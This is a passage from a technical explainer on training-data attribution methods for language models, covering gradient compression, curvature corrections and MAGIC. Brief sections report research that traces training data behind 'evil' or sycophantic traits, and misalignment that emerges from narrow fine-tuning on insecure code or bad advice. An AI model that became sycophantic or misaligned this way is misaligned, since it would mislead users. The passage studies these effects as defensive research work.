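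Baser and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on categories. They study model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter one stored fact and often changes its answers about other facts too. For 1,000 pairs, each made up of an edited fact and another fact, they compared the two facts' hidden states at a single layer about a third of the way through the model. Across three models and five editing methods, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with how much the model's output changed on the other fact, compared with 0.39 to 0.69 for the gradient cosine. A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper gives lower figures for hidden states in Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71, but the chosen layer was within one percentage point of the best layer in every case.

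These results may not carry over to ordinary training. ROME, one of the editing methods, makes a single targeted change to a layer's weights, and the change's effect on another fact depends directly on how similar the two facts' activations are at that layer. Hidden-state similarity is therefore a natural predictor of the edit's side effects. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes many layers over many steps.

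### What is missing without a loss term

Baser and colleagues predict the size of a change, but not whether it makes the answer better or worse. Hidden-state similarity generally has this limitation because it keeps only the similarity from the three-part formula (loss term, similarity, loss term).

Suppose a test comment is toxic, and the training set contains two copies of it, one labelled toxic and one labelled non-toxic. If the hidden states are computed from the comment alone, both copies have a similarity of 1 to the test comment. But if the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, the two copies' gradients are equal and opposite, so one copy is a proponent and the other an equally strong opponent. With a language model, the hidden state can cover both the question and the answer. The two copies would then have different similarities, but we couldn't tell from them which copy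 helped.

Hidden-state similarity also doesn't measure how much the model could still learn from an example. If the model already fits a training example, that example's gradient is near zero, but its hidden state can still be close to the test example's. This can help when the model fits the example because it learned from it earlier, as with the handwritten zeros that TracIn missed. But similarity alone can't distinguish that case from one where the model already fit the example before training.

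### Comparing training data with a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test loss with a direction in the hidden states that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If v is that direction and a(x′) is the hidden state for a test input, the concept's strength is v · a(x′). Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity in the influence function in place of the gradient of the test loss:

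score(z) = ∇(v · a(x′))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The score estimates how a training example affects the strength of the trait, rather than the probability of one exact answer.

A series of approximations then removes the gradients from the formula. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the parameters. Replacing the Hessian with the identity and applying the chain rule gives vᵀ J(x′) J(x)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂a(x). Treating J(x′) J(x)ᵀ as the identity too leaves vᵀ ∂ℓ/∂a(x), which no longer involves the test input. The next step replaces the loss derivative with the difference between two hidden states, one for the training answer and one for the answer the model would have generated on its own. The resulting score is called the projection difference. Dropping the hidden state for the model's own answer leaves v · a(x), the vector filter, which measures only how strongly the training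 text expresses the trait.

Each step makes the score faster to compute but discards information. For 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to calculate the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. But the vector filter gives a high score to an "evil" answer even if the model would already have produced it and training on it would change little.

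Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, so another language model judged how evil the retrained models' answers were. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, both when the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and when they kept only those. The two methods that need less computation also beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training text resembles the trait. On the mathematics data, where the mistakes don't look evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

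The vector filter did best on a collection of real conversations with a small share of toxic messages. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

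## How can gradients be stored for millions of training examples?

Each query, which computes the scores for one test example, needs a gradient for every training example. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes (GB), and a million take up 16,000 terabytes (TB). Recomputing the gradients for each query takes about as much work as one pass of training, which often costs over a million dollars for a large language model, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Many systems therefore compute each training gradient once and store a compressed copy.

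### Random projection

In the toy model, training example A has gradient (−2, −4) and the test example has gradient (−4, −2), so their dot product is 16. We can compress each gradient to a single number by tossing a coin for each coordinate to decide whether to add or subtract it, using the same tosses for both gradients. If the two tosses agree, the compressed numbers are both −6 or both 6, and their product is 36. If the tosses differ, the numbers are 2 and −2, and their product is −4. The two cases are equally likely, so the average product is 16, the true dot product.

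A single product is a poor estimate, but the average of many is a good one. Random projection takes d such measurements at once. In the version Pruthi and colleagues describe, a matrix G with d rows and one column per parameter contains random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The average of GᵀG is then the identity matrix, so

average of (Gg) · (Gg′) = g · g′

The standard error of one estimate is

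‖g‖ ‖g′‖ √((1 + cos²)/d)

where cos is the cosine between the two gradients. The error doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Halving it takes four times as many stored numbers, and it grows in proportion to both norms. The next table shows the effect for a test gradient of norm 1. The first two rows are the training gradients used earlier to show how an outlier can outrank a more relevant example.

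| Training gradient | True score | Standard error, d = 1,024 | Standard error, d = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 10, cosine 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.039 |
| Norm 0.2, cosine 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Norm 10, cosine 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.039 |

The gradient in the bottom row has a true score of zero, but with 1,024 numbers it outranks the one in the middle row about 27% of the time. Projection noise can therefore also push long gradients to the top of a ranking.

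Dividing by the norms makes the error about the same for every training example, roughly 1/√d for small cosines. This error can still be too large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) traces behaviour learned in reinforcement learning back to the model's own training attempts. It estimates the noise from projecting to 128 numbers at about 0.09, comparable to the signal, and keeps 65,536 numbers instead. An earlier version of its code kept only the gradient entries for the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 rows of the word-embedding table and left out the tokens that triggered the behaviour. A random projection avoids this because every parameter contributes to the result.

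The matrix G is itself a problem because it has d times as many entries as the model has parameters. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting an 8-billion-parameter model's gradient to about 4,000 numbers would require a 128 TB matrix.

### The two factors of a linear layer's gradient

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. As with the last layer earlier, the chain rule gives

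∇_W ℓ = δ xᵀ, where δ = ∂ℓ/∂y

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, which means that the matrix has rank one. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but the 8,192 numbers in δ and x are enough to reconstruct its gradient. The dot product of two such gradients also splits in two:

(δ xᵀ) · (δ′ x′ᵀ) = (δ · δ′)(x · x′)

For example, let δ = (1, −2), x = (3, 1), δ′ = (2, −1) and x′ = (1, 2). Then δ · δ′ = 4 and x · x′ = 5, so the gradients' dot product is 20. Computing the full gradients gives the same result: δxᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2), δ′x′ᵀ has rows (2, 4) and (−1, −2), and their dot product is 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 20.

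In a language model, the layer processes one vector for each token, and the gradient is a sum over tokens:

∇_W ℓ = Σ δₜ xₜᵀ

Computing the dot product between two texts then means comparing every token in one with every token in the other. Two texts of 500 tokens each have 250,000 such pairs. In the layer above, comparing them all takes about 120 times as many multiplications as comparing the two full gradients, though one text's factors take up a quarter as much space as its full gradient. For long texts, the exact shortcut is therefore slower and saves only a modest amount of space.

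### Projecting each side separately

Pruthi and colleagues combine the two ideas. They draw two independent random matrices, G₁ for the output side and G₂ for the input side, each with √d rows, and compute

(G₁δ)(G₂x)ᵀ

Flattening this √d × √d matrix gives a vector of d numbers. Because G₁ and G₂ are independent, the dot product of two such vectors still equals, on average, the dot product of the full gradients. For a text, one projects δₜ and xₜ for each token, multiplies the projections, and adds up the results, without ever forming the full gradient. In the example from Choe and colleagues, the projection matrices shrink from 128 TB to about 1 GB.

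The estimate is noisier than an ordinary random projection of the same size. Suppose the output sides of two single-token gradients have a cosine of 0.5 and the inputs have a cosine of 0.1, so the gradients' cosine is 0.05. With d = 1,024, each side has only 32 random measurements. The standard error is then about 0.098 times the product of the gradients' norms, compared with 0.031 for an ordinary projection.

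LoGra, from Choe and colleagues, makes this projection easy to add to existing training code. It attaches a side branch of three small layers to each linear layer. The first applies the input projection, the middle one has all-zero weights, and the last expands the result to the size of the layer's output. Because of the zeros, the branch doesn't change what the model computes, but backpropagation still produces a gradient for the middle weights, which is exactly the projected gradient. The projections can be random or can follow the directions in which the layer's inputs and output gradients vary most. Following those directions predicted retraining results better than random projections on two image benchmarks but worse on GPT-2, so Choe and colleagues used random projections for large language models.

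*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which uses the same two-sided projection on a full pretraining corpus. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text and stored 65,536 numbers for each passage, which took 87 TB. They tested how well the scores found passages that stated or taught a given fact. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers per passage. For the largest model, accuracy was still rising, and only memory limits kept them from storing more. They suspect that facts about many different people and places are hard to compress, and that other tasks may need fewer numbers.

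### LoRIF: storing the factors of the projected gradient

An 8-billion-parameter model typically has 224 linear layers, seven in each of 32 blocks. If we project each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix and store it at two bytes per number, each example takes up 224 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or 459 kilobytes (KB).

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) reduce this storage by compressing each projected matrix a second time. They find that a low-rank matrix often approximates the gradient of a long text well, even though that gradient is a sum over many tokens. LoRIF therefore replaces the projected matrix with u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors of 32 numbers, and stores only u and v. It finds them by power iteration, which multiplies by the matrix repeatedly until the strongest direction dominates.

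| Stored for each linear layer | Numbers per layer | One example | A million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | about 36 million on average | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
| Projected matrix | 1,024 | 459 KB | 459 GB |
| Rank-one factors | 64 | 29 KB | 29 GB |

To compare two examples, LoRIF can apply the earlier formula for rank-one matrices, (u · u′)(v · v′), to each layer and sum the results. For each layer, the formula gives the exact dot product of the two approximated matrices without rebuilding either one. If a rank-one approximation loses too much information, LoRIF can use a higher rank c and store c pairs of vectors per layer.

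The savings grow with the size of the projected matrix. Doubling both dimensions quadruples the number of entries but only doubles the length of the factors, so LoRIF can use much larger projections. On GPT-2, quadrupling the number of entries improved the LDS more than quadrupling the rank did, even though it added less storage.

For larger models, where repeated retraining is out of reach, Li and colleagues use the tail-patch score from Chang and colleagues. It takes one more training step on a top-ranked example and measures how much the probability of the query's target text rises, in percentage points. The times below are for a whole batch of queries, 487 for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the other models. (A gibibyte, GiB, is about 1.07 GB.)

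| Model and method | Accuracy | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoGra | LDS 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| GPT-2, LoRIF, rank 32 | LDS 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| GPT-2, LoGra, smaller projection | LDS 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| GPT-2, LoRIF, rank 1 | LDS 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | tail-patch 0.55 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, same projection | tail-patch 0.50 | 81 GiB | 36 s |
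| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, larger projection | tail-patch 0.99 | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | tail-patch 0.18 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, larger projection | tail-patch 0.39 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

At the same projection size, storing factors slightly reduced accuracy on OLMo and saved 95% of the space. Using some of the saved space for a larger projection nearly doubled the score. The best GPT-2 result is less impressive as compression because it needed rank 32, saved only 11% of the space and slowed queries.

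A LoGra query on GPT-2 took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading gradients from disk. Storing rank-one factors of the same projected matrices cut the query to 11 seconds, mostly because there was less data to read.

### GraSS: discarding coordinates at random

LoRIF saves space, while GraSS mainly saves time when building the store. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GRASS*, start from two observations. A single example's gradient often contains many zeros, and neighbouring work on model compression suggests that many of the remaining entries are redundant. Their version for linear layers, FactGraSS, has three steps. With 4,096 stored numbers per layer, it works like this:

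1. Keep the same 128 randomly chosen entries of every δₜ, and 128 of every xₜ, and discard the rest.
2. Multiply these shortened vectors and add up the tokens, giving a 128 × 128 piece of the layer's gradient.
3. Assign each of the 16,384 entries at random to one of 4,096 buckets, give it a random sign, and add up each bucket.

The last step is a sparse random projection. Each entry affects one stored number instead of all 4,096, which makes it fast.

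On GPT-2, FactGraSS with 4,096 numbers per layer reached an LDS of 0.236 and took 6.3 seconds to compress the gradients. LoGra reached 0.234 in 22.2 seconds. Keeping 64 random entries on each side and skipping the sparse projection did just as well (0.239), but this shortcut isn't reliable. On a model that generates piano music, with 8,192 numbers in total, keeping random coordinates gave an LDS of only 0.147. GraSS, which keeps more coordinates and then projects them, reached 0.341 in 2.7 seconds. The structured projection that TRAK normally uses reached 0.401 but took 270 seconds.

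On Llama 3.1 8B, FactGraSS compressed 73,811 tokens per second and LoGra compressed 26,863. The gap was much smaller for the whole process of computing, compressing and saving gradients, at 8,681 and 7,367 tokens per second, so FactGraSS built the store about 18% faster. The store was the same size with either method because both save the same number of values.

### One bit per number

Another way to save space is to store each number less precisely. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduce each stored number to its sign. Their method, EOGP, first chooses which directions are worth storing, separately for each linear layer:

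1. It fits EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to the curvature of the loss, and keeps the directions with the most curvature, 262,144 per layer in the larger models. It also rescales each direction to build in half of the inverse-Hessian correction. The query gets the other half.
2. It applies principal component analysis to 10,000 training gradients to find the combinations of these directions that vary most, and keeps, for example, 2,048 of them.
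3. It stores the sign of each of the 2,048 coordinates, plus one scale for the layer, their average absolute value.

Suppose a training example has coordinates (0.6, −0.4, 0.7, −0.3). EOGP stores the signs (+, −, +, −) and the scale 0.5. The query keeps full precision. If its coordinates are (1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the exact dot product is 0.82 and the one-bit estimate is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4) = 0.65. With thousands of coordinates, such errors can partly cancel.

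In the model with 224 linear layers, storing 1,024 signs and a two-byte scale per layer would take 29 GB for a million examples, the same as storing the rank-one factors. With 2,048 signs per layer, one example's gradient in OLMo 2 32B takes 115.6 KB, about 1/540,000 of its uncompressed size of 62.4 GB.

On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF with 1,536 KB. For larger OLMo 2 models, Heo and colleagues instead measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, using 1,000 training examples and 100 queries. EOGP also scored highest on this measure, but the measure may favour it because EOGP itself uses EK-FAC. Two results reduce this concern. Giving LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC correction did not close the gap, and on GPT-2, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC generally had a higher LDS.

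One bit seems to be sufficient because of the choice of directions. With 96 KB per example on GPT-2, EOGP's one-bit scores had a median correlation of 0.92 with its own 16-bit scores. For LoGra with random projections, reducing the stored numbers to signs left a correlation of only 0.09.

EOGP also needs a large, fixed amount of storage. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the matrices used in the second step take up 481 GB, however many examples there are. That is about four times the 116 GB needed to store a million compressed examples. With 100 million examples, the matrices add only about 4% to the storage needed.

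### Compression without a curvature correction

LoGra, TrackStar, LoRIF and EOGP all include an inverse-Hessian correction, but compression doesn't require one. When Li and colleagues used LoGra's projected gradients to compute plain dot products on OLMo-3-7B, the store was the same size as with the correction, and the queries took 781 seconds instead of 782.

SimpleLoRIF, from Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) in *Follow the Gradient*, keeps LoRIF's rank-one factors and drops the correction. It is meant to find fine-tuning data that makes a model less safe, which requires only a ranking. The researchers also restricted the gradients to the last four blocks, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Unlike Li and colleagues, they found that projection size had little effect. They tested this by checking whether the gradients could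 predict which mathematics questions a model would newly answer correctly after training, a task that probably needs less detail than finding the one passage that taught a fact.

The two choices affect each other through memory. A full correction for one layer needs a square matrix with a row and a column for every stored number. With 65,536 numbers per layer, that is 4.3 billion entries. LoRIF keeps only the matrix's strongest directions, which lets it combine large projections with a correction.

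LoGra applies the correction after projecting the gradients, EOGP applies it before, and TrackStar applies it partly before and partly after. Hu and colleagues point out that correcting after projection isn't covered by the usual mathematical guarantee for random projections, which applies to distances and dot products between gradients but not to dot products with an inverse Hessian in the middle. Projecting the Hessian discards any interaction between the directions the projection keeps and those it drops.

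### Searching the stored gradients

When a score is a single dot product between stored vectors, finding the top training examples is a standard search problem. Pruthi and colleagues suggest putting TracInCP in this form by joining an example's gradients from all the checkpoints into one long vector. If each checkpoint's part of the training vector is multiplied by that checkpoint's learning rate, the dot product with the query vector equals the TracInCP score. A search for the highest dot products finds the proponents, and the same search with the query vector's sign reversed finds the opponents.

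The two-sided projection suits this kind of search because it produces one flat vector. Storing the projections of δ and x separately would save space, but the score would then be a product of two dot products, which ordinary search software can't look up directly. LoRIF's factors have the same drawback, and LoRIF reads the entire store for each batch of queries.

An exact search compares the query with every example. Chang and colleagues do this for all 365 million passages, which takes about 24 trillion multiplications per query. Approximate search is faster because it groups similar vectors into clusters in advance and compares the query only with vectors in the few closest clusters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to search about 11 billion pieces of training text, and compresses the vectors further to keep the index in memory. This shows that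 approximate search can reach this scale, but the vectors are text embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so the paper does not show how many influential examples the search would miss with gradients.

Many search tools rank vectors by smallest distance rather than largest dot product. The two rankings are the same when all the vectors have length 1, so these tools work for gradient cosines. Ranking by unnormalized dot products requires a tool that supports them directly. Searching for only the top few examples is not enough for computing an LDS or removing the lowest-scoring 30% of a dataset, because both require a score for every example.

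### Storing or recomputing

Storing gradients saves work only if they are used more than once, because building the store takes a full pass over the training data. If all the queries are known in advance, a system can compute each training gradient once, compare it with every query, save the scores and discard the gradient. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, supports both this approach and stored gradients. Discarding the gradients keeps disk use low and avoids lossy compression, but a new query requires another pass, and each pass can handle only as many queries as fit in memory. Li and colleagues note that an earlier method raises this limit by compressing the query gradients to rank 32 instead of compressing the training gradients.

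Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with an EK-FAC system that recomputes the training gradients, using Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of text. They estimate that the EK-FAC system would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to process 256 queries. At its measured speed, LoGra would take about 59 hours to build a 3.5 TB store and then under two hours to process the same queries. At the prices they quote, the disk space rents for about 11 cents an hour and the GPU for 4 dollars.

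LoGra's reported speedup of 6,500 times over EK-FAC excludes the time spent building the gradient store and depends on processing many queries together. LoGra processed 256 queries at once, while the EK-FAC system processed only four. When LoGra also processed four at a time, the speedup fell to about 130 times, because LoGra loaded the same training gradients for fewer comparisons.

Recomputing gradients can still be worthwhile when accuracy matters most. In the GPT-2 comparison by Li and colleagues, EK-FAC with recomputed gradients took 20 hours but reached an LDS of 0.394, higher than any of the stored-gradient methods, and used only 2.1 GiB of disk. Stored gradients also apply only to the parameters they were computed with, so further fine-tuning makes them out of date. A TracInCP store covering ten checkpoints takes ten times the space of a single-checkpoint store and ten passes over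 the data to build.

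## What is lost by ignoring the curvature of the loss?

A gradient dot product predicts the immediate effect of one training step on the test loss. Later steps can undo much of that effect, and the Hessian determines how much survives. Influence functions account for this by assuming that training reaches a minimum, which it rarely does for neural networks. A more general formula tracks an example's effect through the steps that training actually took.

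### Following one example to the end of training

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the formula by giving z a weight of 1 + ε in every batch that contains it. The original run has ε = 0, and setting ε = −1 removes z. Let uₜ be the derivative of the parameters θₜ with respect to ε. Differentiating one step of gradient descent with batch size b gives

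uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) uₜ − (ηₜ/b) ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and the last term appears only if the batch contains z. The first term describes how the rest of training responds to a shift in the parameters. A shift of uₜ changes the batch gradient by Hₜuₜ, so the next step partly reverses the shift in directions of positive curvature.

Applying this rule from the start of training to the end, then taking the dot product with the final test gradient, gives

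score(z, z′) = Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇ℓ(z′; θ_T)ᵀ Pₜ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

where Pₜ = (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁). The sum runs over the steps that used z, and its sign makes proponents positive. Deng and colleagues start from the same formula when they adapt attribution to AdamW.

First-order scores replace Pₜ with the identity, which assumes that later training steps don't change the effect of step t. HyDRA (2021) makes only this change. TracIn also takes the test gradient at θₜ instead of at the end of training. This suits its purpose of dividing up the drop in test loss step by step, but not predicting the effect of removing a training example. Influence functions replace the whole sum with H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂)/n.

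The earlier two-step TracIn example shows the difference. The step on A moves w by (0.1, 0). The step on B then multiplies this shift by I − 0.1H, where H is the outer product of B's input (1, 1) with itself, so the shift becomes (0.09, −0.01). The final test gradient is (−0.915, −0.4575).

| Estimate of A's effect on the test loss | Value |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.1000 |
| Identity in place of Pₜ, final test gradient | 0.0915 |
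| Full formula | 0.0778 |
| Actual rise in test loss when A is removed | 0.0814 |

The full formula is still slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in A's weight to complete removal.

### Steep and flat directions

Suppose that the average loss is quadratic, so its Hessian is constant, and that the learning rate and z's gradient stay constant too. Along a direction with curvature σ, each step keeps a fraction 1 − ησ of the earlier shift and adds a new push of size η. After K steps, the total weight on that component of z's gradient is

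η [1 + (1 − ησ) + … + (1 − ησ)^(K−1)] = (1 − (1 − ησ)^K) / σ

This leaves out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example. The first-order weight is ηK in every direction, and the influence function's weight is 1/σ. With a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 steps, the weights are:

| Curvature | True weight | First-order | Influence function | Influence function, damping 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
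| 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | 5 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 5 | 100 | 4.76 |
| −0.1 | 6.47 | 5 | −10 | 10 |

With curvature 10, each step halves the shift left by earlier steps, so the total shift is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + …, or 0.1, and the first-order weight is 50 times too large. With curvature 0.1, each step removes only 0.5% of the earlier shift, and the first-order weight is 27% too large. In a flat direction, the first-order weight is exactly right, while the influence function divides by zero. In a direction of negative curvature, later steps enlarge the shift, and the undamped influence function has the wrong sign.

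First-order weights are therefore accurate when ηKσ is small. This product can be large even in a run with few steps if the learning rate is high or the loss curves sharply in the given direction.

An error that multiplied every score by the same factor would not affect the ranking. The trouble is that the factor differs between directions. In the toy model used to introduce the Hessian, the curvatures are 10 and 1, and B outranks A by 20 to 16 on the gradient dot product. Suppose we give one of them a little extra weight and train the finished model further at a learning rate of 0.05:

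| Further training | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 steps | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 3 steps | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| 100 steps | 8.75 | 2.00 |
| Influence function | 8.80 | 2.00 |

A overtakes B on the third step. A first-order score would keep B ahead however long training continued.

### A few segments instead of every step

Computing Pₜ exactly requires the curvature at every step. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The weight for a segment is (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, which is nearly the same as in the quadratic example when ησ is small. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. On a clothing-image classifier, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.46, compared with 0.16 for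 HyDRA.

The segments also allow for training in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. If the second stage uses the learning rate and number of steps from the table, it preserves about 61% of a first-stage example's effect along a direction with curvature 0.1, and almost nothing along one with curvature 10. An ordinary influence function can't represent this, because it assumes a single minimum for all the data.

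### From an influence function to a dot product

Adding a damping constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal changes the influence function's weight from 1/σ to 1/(σ + λ). If λ is much larger than every curvature, the weight is close to 1/λ in all directions, so

∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z) ≈ (1/λ) ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

In the toy model, A and B tie when λ is 17, and B scores higher for any larger value. At λ = 1,000, their scores are 0.0159 and 0.0198, almost exactly their dot products divided by 1,000. A heavily damped influence function is therefore nearly proportional to the gradient dot product, so agreement between the two is not evidence that curvature is unimportant.

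More damping also corresponds to shorter training. Bae and colleagues observe that their segment weight behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). In the quadratic example, λ is 0.2, and the last column of the table tracks the true weights fairly well when the curvature is positive.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that damping is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty centred on the final parameters. Damping or something similar is necessary because the Hessians of neural networks are generally not invertible. Their method avoids the inversion by running noisy training steps near the final parameters, recording the losses on the training and test examples, and using the negative covariance of the two losses as the score. To first order, this score matches the damped influence function, but it also reflects higher-order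 features of the loss. Its accuracy depends on how well the noisy steps explore the region, which is hard to guarantee.

### Scores from the final model as forecasts of further training

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no checkpoints and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution should then instead measure how sensitive the model is to each training example. Their reference measurement trains the final model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and takes the difference in test loss. The run on all the data is needed because further training would change an unconverged model even if no example were removed. They average the results over many random data orders.

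Both families of scores follow from approximating this measurement. Let R be the summed training loss, and let Δθ be the change in parameters. For a small amount of further training, Wei and colleagues choose Δθ to minimise

∇Rᵀ Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ + (λ/2) ‖Δθ‖²

Without the Hessian term, the solution is −∇R/λ. Leaving out training example z changes it by ∇ℓ(z)/λ, so the estimated change in test loss is the dot product of the training and test gradients, divided by λ. Keeping the Hessian term gives the damped influence function plus a correction for a model that has not converged. Existing methods omit that correction.

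Wei and colleagues compared eight methods' estimates with the results of actual further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 images and film-review sentences. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged the results over 100 data orders. The gradient dot product was initially among the methods most similar to the true effects, but it became less accurate as further training continued. Two standard influence-function methods held steady or improved, but never became as accurate as the dot product at its best. Every method did much worse on the images and sentences than on the tabular data.

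The quadratic example predicts the dot product's decline, but it does not explain the influence functions' disappointing performance. Errors in the inverse Hessian are a likely cause. The damping may also have been wrong for some lengths of training, since both methods used the same constant throughout.

DataInf, another method in the comparison, behaved almost exactly like a dot product, and the cosine similarity between the two methods' scores was typically above 0.95. DataInf inverts a separate damped matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, instead of averaging the matrices and then inverting. Each matrix contains curvature in only one direction within a layer. If the examples' gradients point in many different directions, averaging the inverses leaves little of the curvature correction.

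### Where cheap scores should work

These results suggest three situations in which a first-order score should do well.

Ignoring curvature should matter less in short fine-tuning, because later steps have little chance to undo an example's effect. Bae and colleagues tested two models trained for just three passes over data with corrupted targets or labels. TracIn predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, although influence functions had done better on models trained to near convergence. SOURCE outperformed both. The TracIn result fits the prediction, but TracIn also used three checkpoints while influence functions used one, so curvature may not explain the whole difference.

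A first-order score should also rank examples correctly if their gradients lie mostly in directions of similar curvature. If every relevant direction had curvature 10, the scores in the quadratic example would all be 50 times too large, but their order would still be right.

Finally, a dot product can outperform an influence function whose inverse Hessian is poorly estimated. Estimation errors matter most when the curvature is small. Estimating a curvature of 0.01 as 0.02 halves its undamped weight from 100 to 50, whereas an error of 0.01 in a curvature of 10 barely changes the weight. Kreer and colleagues note that EK-FAC's simplified form of the Hessian introduces errors that fitting it to more data does not remove.

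### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, introduced by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computes the effect of a small change in each example's weight exactly, without approximating the Hessian. It works backwards. For plain gradient descent, it starts with the test gradient at the end of training, Δ_T = ∇ℓ(z′; θ_T), and repeats two operations at each earlier step:

1. Take the dot product of Δₜ₊₁ with the gradient of each example in the batch, and multiply by ηₜ/b. This is the example's score for the step.
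2. Set Δₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) Δₜ₊₁ and move back one step.

The scores are still gradient dot products, but the test gradient is adjusted for all the later steps. In the two-step run, this adjusted gradient is (−0.778, −0.320) when MAGIC reaches the step on A, where TracIn would use (−1, −0.5). One backward pass scores every training example for one test example, and it never forms a full Hessian because it only multiplies Hessians by vectors.

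Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents modifying them as central to making such calculations useful for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

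Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The scores fell when they removed more data, because the calculation is exact only for small changes in the weights of training examples. Fixing these random choices makes near-perfect prediction possible, but it makes the test harder for methods designed to predict the average over many runs.

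Explaining many predictions this way takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that need fewer backward passes. Because differentiation is linear, a single pass started from any weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of the test examples' scores. The methods choose a few informative sums and estimate each test example's scores from the results, with an additional forward calculation for each pass. MAGE is designed to recover the scores' values, and SPELL is designed to predict the results of retraining. Each did better than the available alternatives at its own task on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

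### A test on arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic, written as worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures or code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but the researchers used problems that add and then multiply only for testing. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, eventually solved all 200 test problems.

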